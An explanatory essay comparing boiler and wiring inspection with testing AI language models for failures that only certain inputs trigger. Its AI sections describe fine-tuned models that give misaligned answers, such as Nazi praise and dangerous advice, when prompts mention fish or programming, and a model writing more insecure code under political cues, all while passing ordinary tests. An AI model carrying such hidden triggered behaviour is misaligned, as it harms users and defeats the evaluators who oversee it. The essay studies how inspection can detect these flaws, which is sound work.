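# How inspecting for physical defects differs from inspecting for input-triggered failures

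## Defects, triggers and failures

Safety inspection is the examination of a machine, building or other system for flaws that could cause it to do harm. A steam boiler inspector looks for corrosion, cracks and worn fittings, which are present whether or not the boiler is running. Insurers and governments now also want inspections of artificial intelligence (AI) systems, but many of the failures that worry them appear only when a system receives a particular kind of input. An inspector who never supplies that input can find nothing wrong.

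On April 3, 2017, a steel pressure vessel in the steam system of the Loy-Lange Box Company in St. Louis, Missouri, burst at the bottom. The explosion killed an employee and threw the vessel into the air. It came down through the roof of another business and killed three more people. *Pressure Vessel Explosion at Loy-Lange Box Company* (2022), by the U.S. Chemical Safety and Hazard Investigation Board (CSB), attributes the rupture to corrosion by oxygen dissolved in the water, which pitted and thinned the steel until it could no longer hold the pressure. CSB investigators found that the metal in the area that tore was 0.08 inch thick, when it should have been 0.25 inch.

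Loy-Lange knew of corrosion in the vessel as early as 2004. A contractor repaired the bottom in 2012 but replaced only the centre, which left a ring of old steel around the new plate. Photographs that employees took three days before the explosion show leaks from that ring. According to a CSB (2022) presentation, operators shut the steam system down as normal on the Friday evening, and the vessel exploded at around 7:20 on Monday morning, during a normal startup. An inspector who measured the ring on the Sunday, while the system was shut down, would have found it dangerously thin.

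A language model, a computer program trained on a great deal of text to answer written requests, or prompts, can have failures that only certain inputs trigger. Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026), in *Conditional misalignment*, gave OpenAI's model GPT-4o extra training on recipes. In one version of the training set, 80% of the recipes were ordinary dishes without fish and 20% were fish dishes with a poisonous ingredient. They then asked the model eight general questions, each in a plain version and in a version that mentioned fish or the sea, and drew 100 answers to each. They counted how many answers were "misaligned", which in this line of research includes praise for Nazis and dangerous medical advice. None of the answers to a user bored on a road trip were misaligned, compared with 8.7% of the answers to a user bored on a fishing trip. The model also did as well as the original GPT-4o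 on a standard test of truthfulness, so an examiner who asked only ordinary questions would have passed it.

The researchers describe their setup as small-scale and artificial, and even on the fishing trip more than nine answers in ten were harmless. A test of a publicly released model gave a less contrived result, but one that is harder to interpret. The security company CrowdStrike gave 50 programming tasks to DeepSeek-R1, a model from the Chinese company DeepSeek, and varied a phrase about who the code was for. *Security Flaws in DeepSeek-Generated Code Linked to Political Triggers* (CrowdStrike, 2025) reports security flaws in 27.2% of the code when it was for an industrial control system in Tibet, up from an already substantial 19% without any such phrase. Lawfare, an outlet on law and security, suspected CrowdStrike of picking its most extreme figure, since 27.2% comes from one very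 specific scenario.

### Faults, errors and failures

*Basic Concepts and Taxonomy of Dependable and Secure Computing* (Avižienis, Laprie and colleagues, 2004) defines a failure as the event in which the service a system delivers departs from correct service. An error is a part of the system's state that may lead to a failure, and a fault is the error's "adjudged or hypothesized cause".

A fault is active while it produces an error and dormant the rest of the time. The input that activates a dormant fault is called its activation pattern. Suppose a program computes the average of a list by dividing the sum by the number of entries, and its author forgot about empty lists. The fault is dormant for every list with something in it. An empty list activates it, and the program tries to divide by zero, enters a bad state and crashes. Most internal faults go back and forth between dormant and active.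 An error may also never lead to a noticeable failure, because the program may overwrite the bad value or never need it, or a spare component may make up for it.

A defect, or fault, is a flaw that can cause a system to fail. It is latent if it has not yet caused a failure. A trigger is the input or circumstance that makes the defect cause a failure, and a failure is the event in which the system does something dangerous or stops doing what it should. "Latent" and "dormant" overlap but have different meanings. A fault is active when it is producing errors and dormant when it is not. An active fault is still latent if none of its errors has ever reached outside the system, while a fault that crashed the program last week is no longer latent but may be dormant today.

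In the St. Louis vessel, the thinned ring was the defect, the pressure of the Monday startup was the trigger and the rupture was the failure. The leaks on the Friday were small failures of the same ring and a warning of the large one. In the fish experiment, the misaligned answer is the failure and the mention of the sea is the trigger. The poisoned recipes are a fault in how the researchers made the model, but the defect those recipes left inside it is harder to identify than a thin place in a steel plate.

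The two kinds of inspection also differ in how easily a failure can be recognized. Nobody disputes that a vessel has burst, but Avižienis and colleagues allow that other failures "can be subjective and disputable", as failures in a language model's answers often are. CrowdStrike used another language model to grade its 30,250 responses per model. When checked against a human annotator on a sample of 85, this judge identified vulnerable code with 91% accuracy. Any measured failure rate therefore depends partly on the judge.

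### Dispositions and their basis

In philosophy, a disposition is a tendency to respond in a certain way if a certain condition arises. McKitrick (1999), in *The Metaphysics of Dispositions*, explains the parts of a disposition with a fragile glass. Fragility is the disposition, striking the glass is the circumstance that brings it out, and shattering is its manifestation. The properties of the glass that cause it to shatter when struck are the causal basis of its fragility. A glass in a cupboard is fragile even though nothing is happening to it.

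The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Dispositions* (2006) explains why many philosophers think the simplest account of dispositions is too simple. On that account, an object is disposed to give response M in condition C if, and only if, it would give M were C to occur. A tester could then find out whether an object has the disposition by producing C and watching for M. In one counterexample, due to C. B. Martin, a dead electrical wire is attached to a device that senses when a conductor is about to touch the wire and makes the wire live at that moment. The wire conducts when touched, even though it was dead until then. In another, a fragile glass survives being struck because it is surrounded by packing material, but it is still fragile.

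David Lewis revised the conditional analysis to include the disposition's basis. On his account, an object has a disposition if it has some intrinsic property (one that belongs to the object itself, whatever its surroundings) that would join with the condition to cause the response if the object kept the property for long enough. This solves the problem of the dead wire, which has no such property. It does not obviously solve the problem of the packed glass, which keeps its molecular structure throughout and still does not break. Sungho Choi and others answer more bluntly that a packed glass is not disposed to break when struck, only to break when struck without the packing.

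Inspectors face a practical version of the same dispute. A test of responses can mislead when something outside the object causes or blocks the response. CrowdStrike therefore ran DeepSeek-R1 directly instead of using DeepSeek's own app, where additional filters might have changed the answers. Such a filter is like packing material that keeps a fragile glass from breaking. Whether the filtered product counts as safe depends on whether the filter will always be there.

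The same disposition can have different bases in different objects. Some things are fragile because their atomic structure is irregular, and others because the bonds between their molecules are weak, so an inspector can know what response to fear without knowing what state to look for. Elizabeth Prior, Robert Pargetter and Frank Jackson, whose definition the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy quotes, also allow for dispositions in which the basis and the trigger together produce only a certain chance of the response. A tendency to give misaligned answers 8.7% of the time would be one example.

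Bursting is a boiler's response to pressure, just as a language model's output is its response to an input. The St. Louis vessel was disposed to burst under working pressure because its steel was thin. Engineers know how thickness affects stress, so an inspector can measure the steel and work out how the vessel will respond without seeing it burst. In a thin-walled vessel, the stress in the metal is roughly inversely proportional to its thickness, so steel worn from 0.25 inch to 0.08 inch carries about three times the stress at the same pressure.

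### How a language model produces an answer

A language model also has a lasting state, its weights, which are numbers fixed during training. When a prompt arrives, the program cuts the text into short pieces called tokens and turns each into a list of numbers. It then combines those numbers with the weights in many steps. The intermediate results, called activations, depend on the prompt. The last step yields a probability for every token that could come next. The program picks one at random according to those probabilities, adds it to the text and repeats the process until the answer is complete.

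Because of random sampling, the same prompt can produce a harmless answer one time and a harmful one the next. Dubiński and colleagues drew 100 answers per question for this reason, and CrowdStrike sent each prompt five times. Avižienis and colleagues distinguished solid faults, which testers can reproduce at will, from elusive ones. They wrote that most faults remaining in large, complex software are elusive because they depend on rare combinations of internal state and outside requests. Random sampling adds a separate difficulty, because a tester may find the right trigger and still see a good answer.

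The weights do not vary from one answer to the next. Jason Clinton of Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, wrote in a comment that each server loads the same model file, which "never changes". The programmer Simon Willison republished the comment on his blog (Willison 2024, entry for April 15). Copies do differ in what they are working on. *Thoughts on Claude's Constitution* (2026), an essay on the document that sets out how Claude should behave, notes that separate instances have separate contexts and share no memory.

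Lewis held that exact duplicates under the same laws of nature have the same dispositions. If so, a test of one copy of a model is informative about every copy that runs on the same weights, software and settings, and a dangerous disposition in one of these copies is present in all of them. Two boilers of the same design, however, corrode differently, so someone has to inspect both.

So the weights persist, as the boiler's steel does, but they differ from the steel in whether anyone can find the danger by examining them. DeepSeek published the weights of DeepSeek-R1, which has 671 billion parameters. CrowdStrike found that the model refused to write code for the Falun Gong, a spiritual movement banned in China, in 45% of cases, sometimes after generating a detailed plan for the task. No outside filter was running, so the company reasonably inferred that the refusals must come from the weights.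 But it discovered the refusals by sending prompts, and could offer only possible explanations for them even though it had access to the system's whole state.

### When inspecting a state works

Four conditions make it possible to judge a system's safety by examining its state. They are meant for comparing boilers, wiring, software and neural networks, and do not come from any code or standard. How well a language model meets them is not yet settled. The conditions concern only what an inspection could find, not whether one takes place. The City of St. Louis was responsible for inspecting the Loy-Lange vessel, but the CSB found that it never did, because the city was short of staff and the company complied poorly with the rules.

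1. The defect lasts between failures. The ring in St. Louis was as thin on the idle weekend as it was under steam. Martin's wire, by contrast, is dead whenever nobody is about to touch it. A model's weights last, but its activations belong to one input at a time. If the danger were legible only in the activations, it would be there to read only while the model was processing the right prompt.

2. An inspector can observe the defect without causing the failure. An ultrasonic gauge measures the thickness of a steel wall while the vessel is cold and empty. Striking a glass to learn whether it is fragile leaves no glass. Language models are unusual in this respect, since a tester can provoke a harmful answer in private, read it and lose nothing. That holds as long as the model only writes text and nobody acts on it.

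3. The signs have a known meaning. The St. Louis vessel had a required minimum thickness, and the CSB faulted the 2012 repair because the contractor had likely left steel in place that was below it. A reading of 0.08 inch on a quarter-inch plate tells an inspector what to do. A weight of 0.08 in a language model tells nobody anything on its own, because its effect depends on the other weights and on the prompt.

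4. One test covers many operating conditions. A sound vessel that can hold its highest permitted pressure can ordinarily hold every lower one, so a single measurement answers for all of them until corrosion has taken more of the metal. Prompts have no such order from mild to severe. *The Language of Security* (2026) reports an experiment on prompts for security-relevant code in which the researchers removed exactly one grammatical constituent at a time. Which constituent was missing, and where in the prompt it had stood, significantly affected how likely the model was to write insecure code. A clean result can be just as narrow. Dubiński and colleagues trained models on insecure code and then on up to 10,000 examples of helpful and harmless conversation, much as a developer might try to repair them. Such models could pass the standard questions and still give misaligned answers when a prompt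 contained cues from programming.

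## Boiler inspection and the cracks it could not find

Victorian engineers disagreed about why boilers explode. Some thought that steam could break down into an explosive mixture of gases, and a jury in Leicester still believed something similar in 1866. Others thought that steam standing still in a boiler became much hotter than expected at its pressure, so that opening a valve would mix it with the water and set off a sudden rush of new steam. Under either theory, a boiler in perfect condition could explode without warning, and an inspector could do little to prevent it.

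Edward Marten, chief engineer of an English company that inspected and insured boilers, rejected both theories in *Records of Steam Boiler Explosions* (1872), which reprints papers he read to the Institution of Mechanical Engineers in 1866 and 1870. He argued that usually either the pressure climbs gradually to the bursting point, or wear and corrosion weaken the boiler until it cannot hold its ordinary pressure. Experimenters had more than once let cold water into a red-hot boiler without causing an explosion, though many people believed it would cause one. Marten concluded that most explosions came from defects that people could have fixed if they had known about them. He thought the surest way to find these defects was to examine every part of the boiler frequently, inside and out.

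### What the inspectors did

Fitch's *Some Distinctive Features of Steam Boiler Underwriting* traces boiler insurance to a public meeting in England after a disastrous explosion in 1854. The Manchester Steam Users' Association, which grew out of that meeting the following year, inspected its members' boilers but did not pay for losses. In 1859 the founders of what became the Vulcan company added insurance to inspection. The Hartford Steam Boiler Inspection and Insurance Company, the first of its kind in the United States, followed in 1866. Inspection remained the larger part of what customers bought, and Fitch put its cost at about half of all premium income.

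An external inspection could take place while the boiler was working, and the inspector checked the gauges, safety valves and other fittings. For an internal inspection, the owner had to cool and drain the boiler so that the inspector could climb in and look at the plates, seams, tubes and braces. He also tapped the metal with a hammer, because a cracked plate or a loose stay sounds and feels different from one in good condition. Some boilers also had a hydraulic test, in which the inspector filled the boiler with water and pumped the pressure above its working level.

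Hartford Steam Boiler's inspectors did not do all of this on every visit. According to the company's magazine, *The Locomotive*, they visited 9,204 boilers in November 1889, examined 3,552 both internally and externally, and tested 640 hydraulically. They reported 8,746 defects, called 681 of them dangerous, and judged 36 boilers unsafe for further use.

How much an inspector could see depended on how the owner had installed the boiler. Marten described one with flues too narrow for a man to enter. Corrosion ate holes through its bottom for about three years, and the owner found out only when the boiler nearly ran dry while its pumps were stopped. At another site, someone had covered a set of boilers with ashes to keep the heat in, and the damp ash dangerously thinned the tops in less than two years. People also misjudged corrosion they could see. At Aberaman in Wales, they watched it spread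 for years and thought the pits in the plate too shallow to matter, until two boilers exploded together in 1864.

In 1915 Hartford's inspectors found 178,992 defects and rated 22,077 of them (12%) as dangerous. The table groups the 23 classes that Fitch lists.

| Defects found in 1915 | Number | Dangerous | Share dangerous |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scale and sediment | 69,481 | 3,520 | 5% |
| Corrosion and grooving | 31,433 | 2,101 | 7% |
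| Defective or leaking tubes and flues | 25,826 | 8,158 | 32% |
| Gauges, safety valves and low water | 15,763 | 2,797 | 18% |
| Bracing, stays, rivets and leaking seams | 9,472 | 1,363 | 14% |
| Fractured, burned or laminated plates | 9,035 | 1,032 | 11% |
| Brick settings, blow-off pipes and miscellaneous | 17,982 | 3,106 | 17% |

Scale, the mineral crust left by hard water, was the most common problem, but it was seldom urgent because a workman could remove it. Defective tubes made up the largest class of dangerous defects. Fitch said the inspections had probably prevented some very disastrous explosions. That is plausible, but nobody knows how many of the 22,077 defects would have led to one, and the table counts only the defects inspectors found.

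### The causes of 1,046 explosions

Most of the boiler explosions that Marten could classify came from lasting flaws that were there before the boiler burst. In 1866 he had records of 1,046 explosions since the beginning of the century, which had killed 4,076 people. He considered 397 too uncertain to classify. Of the remaining 649, he attributed 145 to wear and corrosion, 125 to faulty construction or neglected repairs, and 119 to the collapse of internal tubes, mostly because the tubes were too weak. Together these causes account for 389 explosions, or 60% of those he classified.

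Another 137 came from excessive pressure, often because somebody had wedged the safety valve shut or hung too much weight on it. Marten attributed 114 to low water, to scale that kept the water off the plates, or to a brick setting that let the flames reach plates above the water line. Together, these 251 explosions, or about 39%, depended largely on how people ran the boiler or set it in its brickwork. Lightning, building fires and gas explosions in the flues caused the other nine.

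The 39% is probably too high an estimate of the dangers an inspector could not have seen beforehand. A badly placed flue is as permanent as a thin plate, and scale builds up over weeks, so an inspector could have found either. Marten also thought that people blamed low water far too readily. It was the official explanation for a boiler explosion at Abercarn in 1865, but the large tube that had collapsed showed no trace of overheating and had been too weak. His figures for the next four years, when more information was available, give a smaller share. Of 211 explosions in Britain with a known cause, 53 (25%) came from excessive pressure, low water, scale or misplaced flues. He judged that periodic examination would have detected nearly all the faults behind these explosions, including those that careful attendants should have prevented.

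Inspectors dealt with the dangers of operation by checking the devices meant to control them. A weight or spring holds a safety valve shut until the pressure is high enough to lift it. An inspector can see whether someone has added weight and whether the valve is in the right place. Marten found many valves mounted on the steam pipe beyond the stop valve, so an attendant who shut off the steam also cut off the boiler's only outlet. A water gauge shows the level in the boiler. A fusible plug is made of tin or another metal with a low melting point, and the water normally covers it and keeps it cool. If the water falls too far, the plug melts and releases steam.

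In this way an inspector could judge part of how a boiler would be run by examining its present condition. That judgment held only for the day of the visit, since an attendant could hang another weight on the valve the next morning. These devices also sit idle until something goes wrong, so someone has to test them periodically to check that they still work. Marten warned owners not to rely on them in place of a watchful attendant, and even a perfect safety valve would not protect a boiler from corrosion.

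### Why one pressure test covers many pressures

A hydraulic test is a proof test, in which the inspector applies a chosen load to show that the boiler can withstand it. He uses water because it hardly compresses and so stores little energy. If the boiler fails the test, it leaks or splits, whereas the same failure under steam might destroy the building.

The test is informative because pressures, unlike the inputs to a computer program, can be ordered by how much they strain the boiler. In a thin cylindrical shell, the stress around the circumference is approximately the pressure times the radius, divided by the plate thickness. For a boiler 72 inches in diameter with plates 3/8 inch thick, a pressure of 150 pounds per square inch produces a stress in solid plate of 150 × 36 ÷ 0.375, or 14,400 pounds per square inch. At 90 pounds, the stress is 8,640. The lower pressure strains the plate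 in the same way but less, so a boiler that holds 150 pounds should hold any lower pressure that day.

Engineers also left a margin between a boiler's working pressure and its test pressure. After a fatal explosion in London in 1815, a parliamentary committee recommended that every boiler have two safety valves, each set to open at a third of the pressure the boiler had withstood in testing.

But the ordering applies only to pressure, and a working boiler is also heated unevenly. A furnace tube expands more than the cooler shell around it, and plates soften if the water falls too low. A test with cold water reproduces none of this. Marten added that if a large boiler was set in elaborate brickwork, an inspector could hardly see or measure what the pressure was doing to it. He knew of old boilers that had stood a test at double their working pressure without apparent injury, although they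 were dangerously corroded. They may have been strong enough on the day of the test, but the corrosion would continue.

A cracked boiler can pass a pressure test. *Boiler Explosions as Affected by Unsymmetrical Riveted Joints*, a 1911 paper by Barraclough, Gibson and colleagues, describes a locomotive that failed near Thornton in New South Wales. Railway workshops had thoroughly overhauled its boiler and, in November 1904, tested it with warm water at 175 pounds. On December 5, 1905, the train was running downhill at about 40 miles an hour, with the boiler at its normal 140 pounds, when the side plate of the furnace split along about 40 inches. The escaping steam scalded the driver to death. The engine had run 17,000 miles since the overhaul, but the investigators had little doubt that the crack was already well developed when the workshops took the boiler apart.

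The test can also do harm. A high pressure may drive an existing crack deeper without breaking the plate, so that a boiler passes and goes back to work weaker than before. A lower pressure does less damage but lets more weak boilers pass, and engineers disagreed about how high to go. Some recommended twice the working pressure even for old boilers. The New South Wales railways tested new boilers at less than one and a half times the working pressure, and repaired ones at only 20 or 30 pounds above it.

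### How the lap-joint crack formed

Boilermakers formed a shell by rolling flat plates into cylinders. In a lap joint, one edge of the plate overlaps the other and rivets hold them together. The joint was cheap and common, but its shape gave it a weakness.

Pressure inside the boiler pulls the two plates apart around the circumference. Because one plate lies on top of the other, the two pulls are offset by the thickness of the plate, so they tend to twist the joint until the plates line up. If the pull is P and the thickness is t, the turning effect is Pt. Barraclough and colleagues showed that, for two flat plates, each plate has to resist a bending moment of at most Pt/2.

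For a plate of width b and thickness t, the bending stress at the surface is the moment divided by bt²/6, or 3P/bt. The direct stress from the pull P alone is P/bt. The two add up to four times the direct stress on the side where the plates touch, and give a compression of twice the direct stress on the other side. Engineers ordinarily calculated a joint's strength from the direct pull and the metal lost to the rivet holes, and left out the bending. In the Thornton boiler, with a radius of 24 inches and plates 9/16 inch thick, the direct stress at 140 pounds was about 6,000 pounds per square inch. By the formula, the stress at the inner surface could be as high as 24,000. This is a rough upper figure, because a real shell is curved and the plates give a little under load.

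The stress rises and falls every time the boiler heats up or cools down, which engineers called "breathing". Over the years a crack may start on the surface where the plates touch, near the edge of the overlap, and spread through the plate while water corrodes it from within. The patent *Method of facilitating the detection of steam-boiler seam-cracks* describes two places where the crack can begin, both covered by the other plate: the inner face of the outer plate, just above the edge of the inner one, and the outer face of the inner plate.

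Rough work in the boiler shop could start the crack. The last five or six inches of a plate slipped out of the rolls before the rolls could bend them, so that edge stayed nearly straight. To close the joint, one man held a sledgehammer against the outside of the lap while another struck the shell from the inside. This could leave steel of poor ductility with fine cracks along the edge or between the rivet holes, where the plate was weakest.

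### Rochester, 1897, and Brockton, 1905

On November 22, 1897, Patrick Shields, an inspector for Hartford, visited the Graves Elevator Works in Rochester, New York, for an external check of the boiler's gauges and valves. He had been in the boiler room for less than five minutes when the boiler exploded at its usual pressure of 90 pounds, killing him and the fireman.

The boiler was only four years old. The trade journal American Machinist, whose writer had once worked with Shields, found no evidence of carelessness. It printed a letter from Hartford's president, J. M. Allen, who blamed a hidden crack in the lap joint. The company's chief inspector had reached that conclusion by examining the fragments. The joint was out of the fire and behind brickwork, and nobody had noticed a leak. Allen thought no inspection could have found the crack, "save cutting the boiler to pieces".

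Hartford had known of the danger before Shields died. *The Locomotive* had twice printed an article about a piece of plate from a working boiler that everyone believed to be in good condition. Cracks ran along the joint, entirely under the inside lap, and a thick layer of asbestos covered the outside. When someone broke the plate along the cracks, the exposed surface was almost entirely black with age, with bright spots every two or three inches where the metal had still been sound. The company had also sent printed warnings to boilermakers throughout the country.

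The explosion that made the crack famous happened on March 20, 1905, at the R. B. Grover shoe factory in Brockton, Massachusetts. Hartford described it in *The Locomotive* the following month, in an article that a member of a railway preservation forum later transcribed as *The Brockton Boiler Explosion* (2010). The boiler blew up a few minutes before eight in the morning, with about 400 people at work. It brought down a large part of the building and flew 211 feet. The collapse broke the sprinkler pipes, and fire spread through the wreckage. The disaster killed 58 people and injured 117.

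The boiler dated from 1891, and Hartford had inspected and insured it ever since. It had passed a hydraulic test at 150 pounds when new. On December 28, 1904, an inspector examined the inside, found no defects and declared it perfectly safe. According to the factory's records, nobody used the boiler after that until Sunday, March 19, when workers fired it up to replace a larger one. It exploded the next morning.

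Investigators ruled out low water, the usual cause, because they found the fusible plug unmelted. The shell had torn along the riveted seam of the rear plate, and Hartford concluded that a lap-joint crack had weakened it. The company added that it had no positive evidence that the crack existed in December. But if the boiler stood idle for nearly all the time between the inspection and the explosion, the crack had little chance to grow and was most likely already deep when the inspector passed the boiler.

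The inquest heard fifteen witnesses, including five boiler experts, two of them inspectors for the state and three for insurance companies. The experts agreed that lap-joint boilers were liable to such cracks and that no known test could reveal one. The district attorney found no one criminally responsible but placed the moral responsibility on "the man who devised this particular type of boiler".

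All five experts belonged to a profession that would have looked bad if the crack had been detectable, and Hartford itself had passed the boiler. The Thornton investigation provides separate evidence for their view. After the side plate split, the engineers checked whether the matching joint on the other side of the boiler was cracked too. They knew exactly where to look, but it took them a couple of hours to catch a fine steel point in one minute groove. Workers then removed the overlapping plate, and even the uncovered surface showed only the faint marks that are common where two plates meet. The engineers finally bent the plate in a hydraulic press and found that it was cracked from end to end, almost through to the outer surface.

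A man with a lamp inside the Brockton boiler could not have seen a similar crack, however careful he was. Hammering would not have found it either. In the 1990s, Farm Collector, a magazine for owners of old farm machinery, warned that hammer tests do not find lap-seam cracks. According to the magazine, the only reliable methods were x-rays and notching the seam, or cutting into the overlapping edge to expose the plate underneath. A leak would have revealed the crack only after the crack had broken through the plate or reached a rivet hole.

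The crack was a lasting flaw in the steel, like the thin ring in St. Louis, but the inspectors could not see it without taking the boiler apart. Their written reports did not mention this limitation. Hartford Steam Boiler (1907) noted in an October report on two boilers that "the seams show no sign of distress". An inspector could honestly have written the same about the Brockton boiler.

### From inspection to design rules

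If no one can find a defect, one alternative is to use a design that does not develop it. In a butt joint, the plates meet edge to edge, and riveted straps cover the seam on the inside and outside. Because the plates are not offset, the pull runs straight through the joint and does not bend them.

Another lap-joint boiler exploded in Lynn, Massachusetts, on December 6, 1906, before most of the factory's workers had arrived. In *The Lynn Boiler Explosion Dec. 6, 1906*, an online post with newspaper clippings, Austin (2012) writes that the public was so alarmed that the governor spoke about boiler safety in his address the next month. Massachusetts set up a Board of Boiler Rules in 1907 to regulate boiler construction. The American Society of Mechanical Engineers (ASME) followed with a national code dated 1914, which required butt joints for the lengthwise seams of any shell more than 36 inches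 in diameter.

Under these rules, an inspector had to look for lap joints, which he could see from outside the boiler, rather than for the cracks hidden beneath them. The remedy was slow because it applied mainly to new boilers. Barraclough and colleagues believed that in 1911 most boilers in use still had lap joints. Owners could pay for more frequent internal examinations of these boilers, lower their pressure, or scrap them while they still seemed sound.

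Jim Templin, who replied to the transcription of the Brockton article on the forum, blames the way boilermakers made the rivet holes rather than the lap joint itself. Punching a hole makes the metal around it hard and brittle. Drilling does not, and a boilermaker can also ream out a punched hole to remove the damaged metal. Nobody can tell from a finished seam whether the holes were punched, and Templin suspects that inspectors favoured the butt joint because they then didn't need to know how each boiler had been made. He also points out that British makers kept building lap-joint boilers, some for pressures as high as 200 pounds, after they had given up plain punching.

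Two Australian boilers show that the forum post, though weak evidence by itself, is partly right. A steam tram boiler that exploded at Burwood, near Sydney, had rivet holes that were punched but not reamed. The fracture followed a row of rivets, smaller cracks branched off around the holes, and the joint on the opposite side had also cracked along its rivets. The Thornton boiler had drilled holes and good iron plates with no sign of an original flaw, yet it still cracked on both sides, in a straight line along the edge of the overlap rather than along the rivets. Punching seems to have determined where some cracks began and may have hastened them, but the bending in the joint was enough to cause cracks without it.

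Templin also makes the narrower claim that no one has found such a failure in a boiler with an internal furnace and a diameter below 42 inches. The Thornton shell was about 48 inches across at the top, so it does not contradict him. The ASME still allowed lap joints in boilers up to 36 inches in diameter, but only at moderate pressures.

### Measuring how often inspectors find a crack

The witnesses at Brockton could say that a lap-joint crack was almost impossible to find, but nobody had counted how many cracks of a given depth inspectors found and how many they missed. New instruments made such counts more important. X-rays, ultrasound and fluorescent dyes can reveal cracks invisible to the eye, but none of them finds every crack, and aircraft designers need to know how large a crack an inspection might miss.

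Engineers answer this with a probability-of-detection curve, which shows the chance that an inspection will find a crack of each size. To produce one, they take a set of metal parts with cracks of known length, mix them with sound parts, and ask inspectors to examine them without knowing which are which. The sound parts are needed to measure false alarms, because an inspector who rejected everything would otherwise get a perfect score. The engineers then fit a curve to the hits and misses. One common choice is

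POD(a) = 1 / (1 + e^−(α + β ln a)),

where a is the length of the crack and α and β are numbers estimated from the results. The probability rises from near 0 for very small cracks to near 1 for large ones, and a larger β makes the rise steeper. The crack length that inspectors find half the time is e^(−α/β).

Aircraft engineers usually ask for the crack length at which the probability of detection is at least 90%, with 95% confidence. The confidence requirement allows for luck in the trial. Suppose inspectors examine 29 cracks of the same size and find all of them. If their true chance of finding each one were only 90%, they would find all 29 with probability 0.9^29, or about 4.7%. Since that is below 5%, the engineers can conclude with 95% confidence that the probability of detection is at least 90%. Finding 28 out of 28 would not be enough, because 0.9^28 is about 5.2%.

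In the 1970s the US Air Force tested its own inspectors in this way. In a study that became known as "Have Cracks, Will Travel", Lockheed engineers took pieces of aircraft structure with real fatigue cracks to some twenty bases and depots, where about 300 technicians inspected them with their normal equipment. The technicians found cracks less reliably than the Air Force had assumed when it set inspection intervals, and some did far better than others with the same method. Earlier detection figures had come largely from laboratories, where conditions are better and inspectors know there is probably something to find.

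Inspectors can also miss a crack that their instruments are able to detect. On July 19, 1989, a titanium disk in the tail engine of a United Airlines DC-10 broke apart in flight. The fragments cut the lines of all three hydraulic systems that powered the flight controls, and the aircraft crashed at Sioux City, Iowa, killing 112 of the 296 people on board. The National Transportation Safety Board traced the fracture to a tiny flaw formed when the metal was made, from which a fatigue crack had grown over many years of flights. United's workshop had inspected the disk with fluorescent dye 760 flights before the crash. The board estimated that the crack was then nearly half an inch long at the surface, a size this method should normally reveal. It blamed the airline's inspection process for not adequately accounting for the limits of human inspectors.

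How much it helps to repeat an unreliable inspection depends on whether the misses are independent. If they are, and each inspection misses one crack in ten, two inspections together will miss only one in a hundred. But misses are often not independent, as an example with lap joints shows. Suppose a large fleet of boilers contains 1,000 cracks, 900 in open plate and 100 under laps. An inspector finds 90% of the cracks in open plate and none of those under the laps. He finds 810 cracks and misses 190, an overall miss rate of 19%.

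A second inspector, equally good, examines the same boilers with the same lamp and hammer. He finds 81 of the 90 cracks that his colleague missed in open plate, which leaves 9, but he also misses all 100 under the laps. The total missed by both is 109, about three times the 36 or so expected from multiplying their miss rates (0.19 × 0.19 = 0.0361). After a third inspection, about 101 cracks would remain unfound, whereas multiplying the miss rates would give about 7. Further inspections could not bring the total below 100.

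Let q be the chance that one inspection misses a particular crack. If a second inspection has the same chance of missing it, and the two err independently on each crack, both miss it with probability q². The average of q² over all cracks is the square of the average q plus the variance of q. In the example, the average q is 0.19 and the variance is 0.0729, so the two inspectors both miss 0.0361 + 0.0729 = 0.109 of the cracks. Multiplying the average miss rates is correct only if the variance is zero, that is, if every crack is equally hard to find.

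An x-ray examination that found only half of the cracks under the laps, and no others, would cut the number of missed cracks from 109 to 59. It would be worse overall than the inspector's eye, since it would find only 5% of all the cracks, but it would find more of the missed cracks than any number of repeat visits.

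## Wiring and protective devices that fail only under voltage, load or demand

By the 1890s fire insurers were inspecting electric wiring. An inspector could see a bare wire or a loose joint, but he could not tell by eye whether a wire's insulation would hold back the current, because good and bad insulation can look the same until someone puts a voltage across them.

William Henry Merrill, an electrical engineer from MIT, inspected wiring for the Boston Board of Fire Underwriters, an association of insurers. He urged the board to test electrical equipment before it reached the public, but it refused, according to Underwriters Laboratories' authorized history, *Engineering Progress* (2016). Insurers in Chicago then asked him to inspect the 1893 World's Fair, where miles of untried wiring ran close to walls of plaster and jute. They had considered refusing to cover the fair, but his inspections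 helped persuade them to insure it.

In 1894 Merrill opened the testing laboratory that later became Underwriters Laboratories (UL), above a fire patrol station in Chicago. He recalled in his introduction to Brearley's *A Symbol of Safety* (1923) that it had some cheap electrical instruments. The first official report, dated March 24, 1894, concerned an asbestos paper that supposedly resisted both fire and water, neither of which could be checked by looking at a dry sheet. Merrill agreed that the paper was fireproof, but found that it absorbed moisture and so could not count as an insulator.

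UL's engineers tested samples, so they could destroy them. One engineer described the method as "we give it hell". But the result for a sample applies to the goods in shops only if the factory keeps making them the same way. In 1906 UL began issuing labels for individual products, and its inspectors visited the factories to check the products.

### Judging insulation by applying a voltage

Two electrical tests became standard for wire. One measures the resistance of the insulation, and the other shows whether a high voltage will break through it. Brearley included pictures of both.

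To measure the insulation resistance of a building's wiring, an electrician first switches off the supply and disconnects the lamps and appliances, because current through them would hide any leak. He connects one terminal of the instrument to the wire and the other to earth, then applies a steady voltage, typically 500 volts for house wiring today. At first some current flows to charge the wire, so he waits for the reading to settle. The remaining current is leaking through the insulation or across its surface, and dividing the voltage by this current gives the resistance. At 500 volts, a leak of a millionth of an ampere means 500 megohms (500 million ohms), which is excellent. A leak of a thousandth of an ampere means 0.5 megohm, half the minimum under current British wiring rules.

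The reading covers the whole circuit, so a poor result may come from damp insulation all along the wire or from one bad spot. The electrician has to divide the circuit and test each part to find out which.

A breakdown test uses a much higher voltage. In the destructive version, an engineer raises the voltage on a sample until a spark breaks through the insulation. To test finished goods without destroying them, the engineer stops at a chosen level and holds the voltage there, often for a minute. A traditional rule sets this level at twice the working voltage plus 1,000 volts, or 1,460 volts for equipment that runs on 230 volts. A sudden rise in current shows that the insulation has failed.

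A high-voltage test can find thin spots in insulation that a resistance reading misses. Where wear has left only a tenth of the insulation's thickness, the same voltage acts across a tenth of the distance, so the electrical stress is about ten times as great. Like the pressure test on a boiler, this is a proof test, so wiring that passes at a high voltage does not need to be tested at lower ones.

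In both tests the inspector applies a voltage and reads the response to learn the condition of the insulation, which will be much the same the next day. He can infer the condition from the response because engineers know how thickness, moisture and damage affect leakage and breakdown.

### Faults that need vibration, moisture or current

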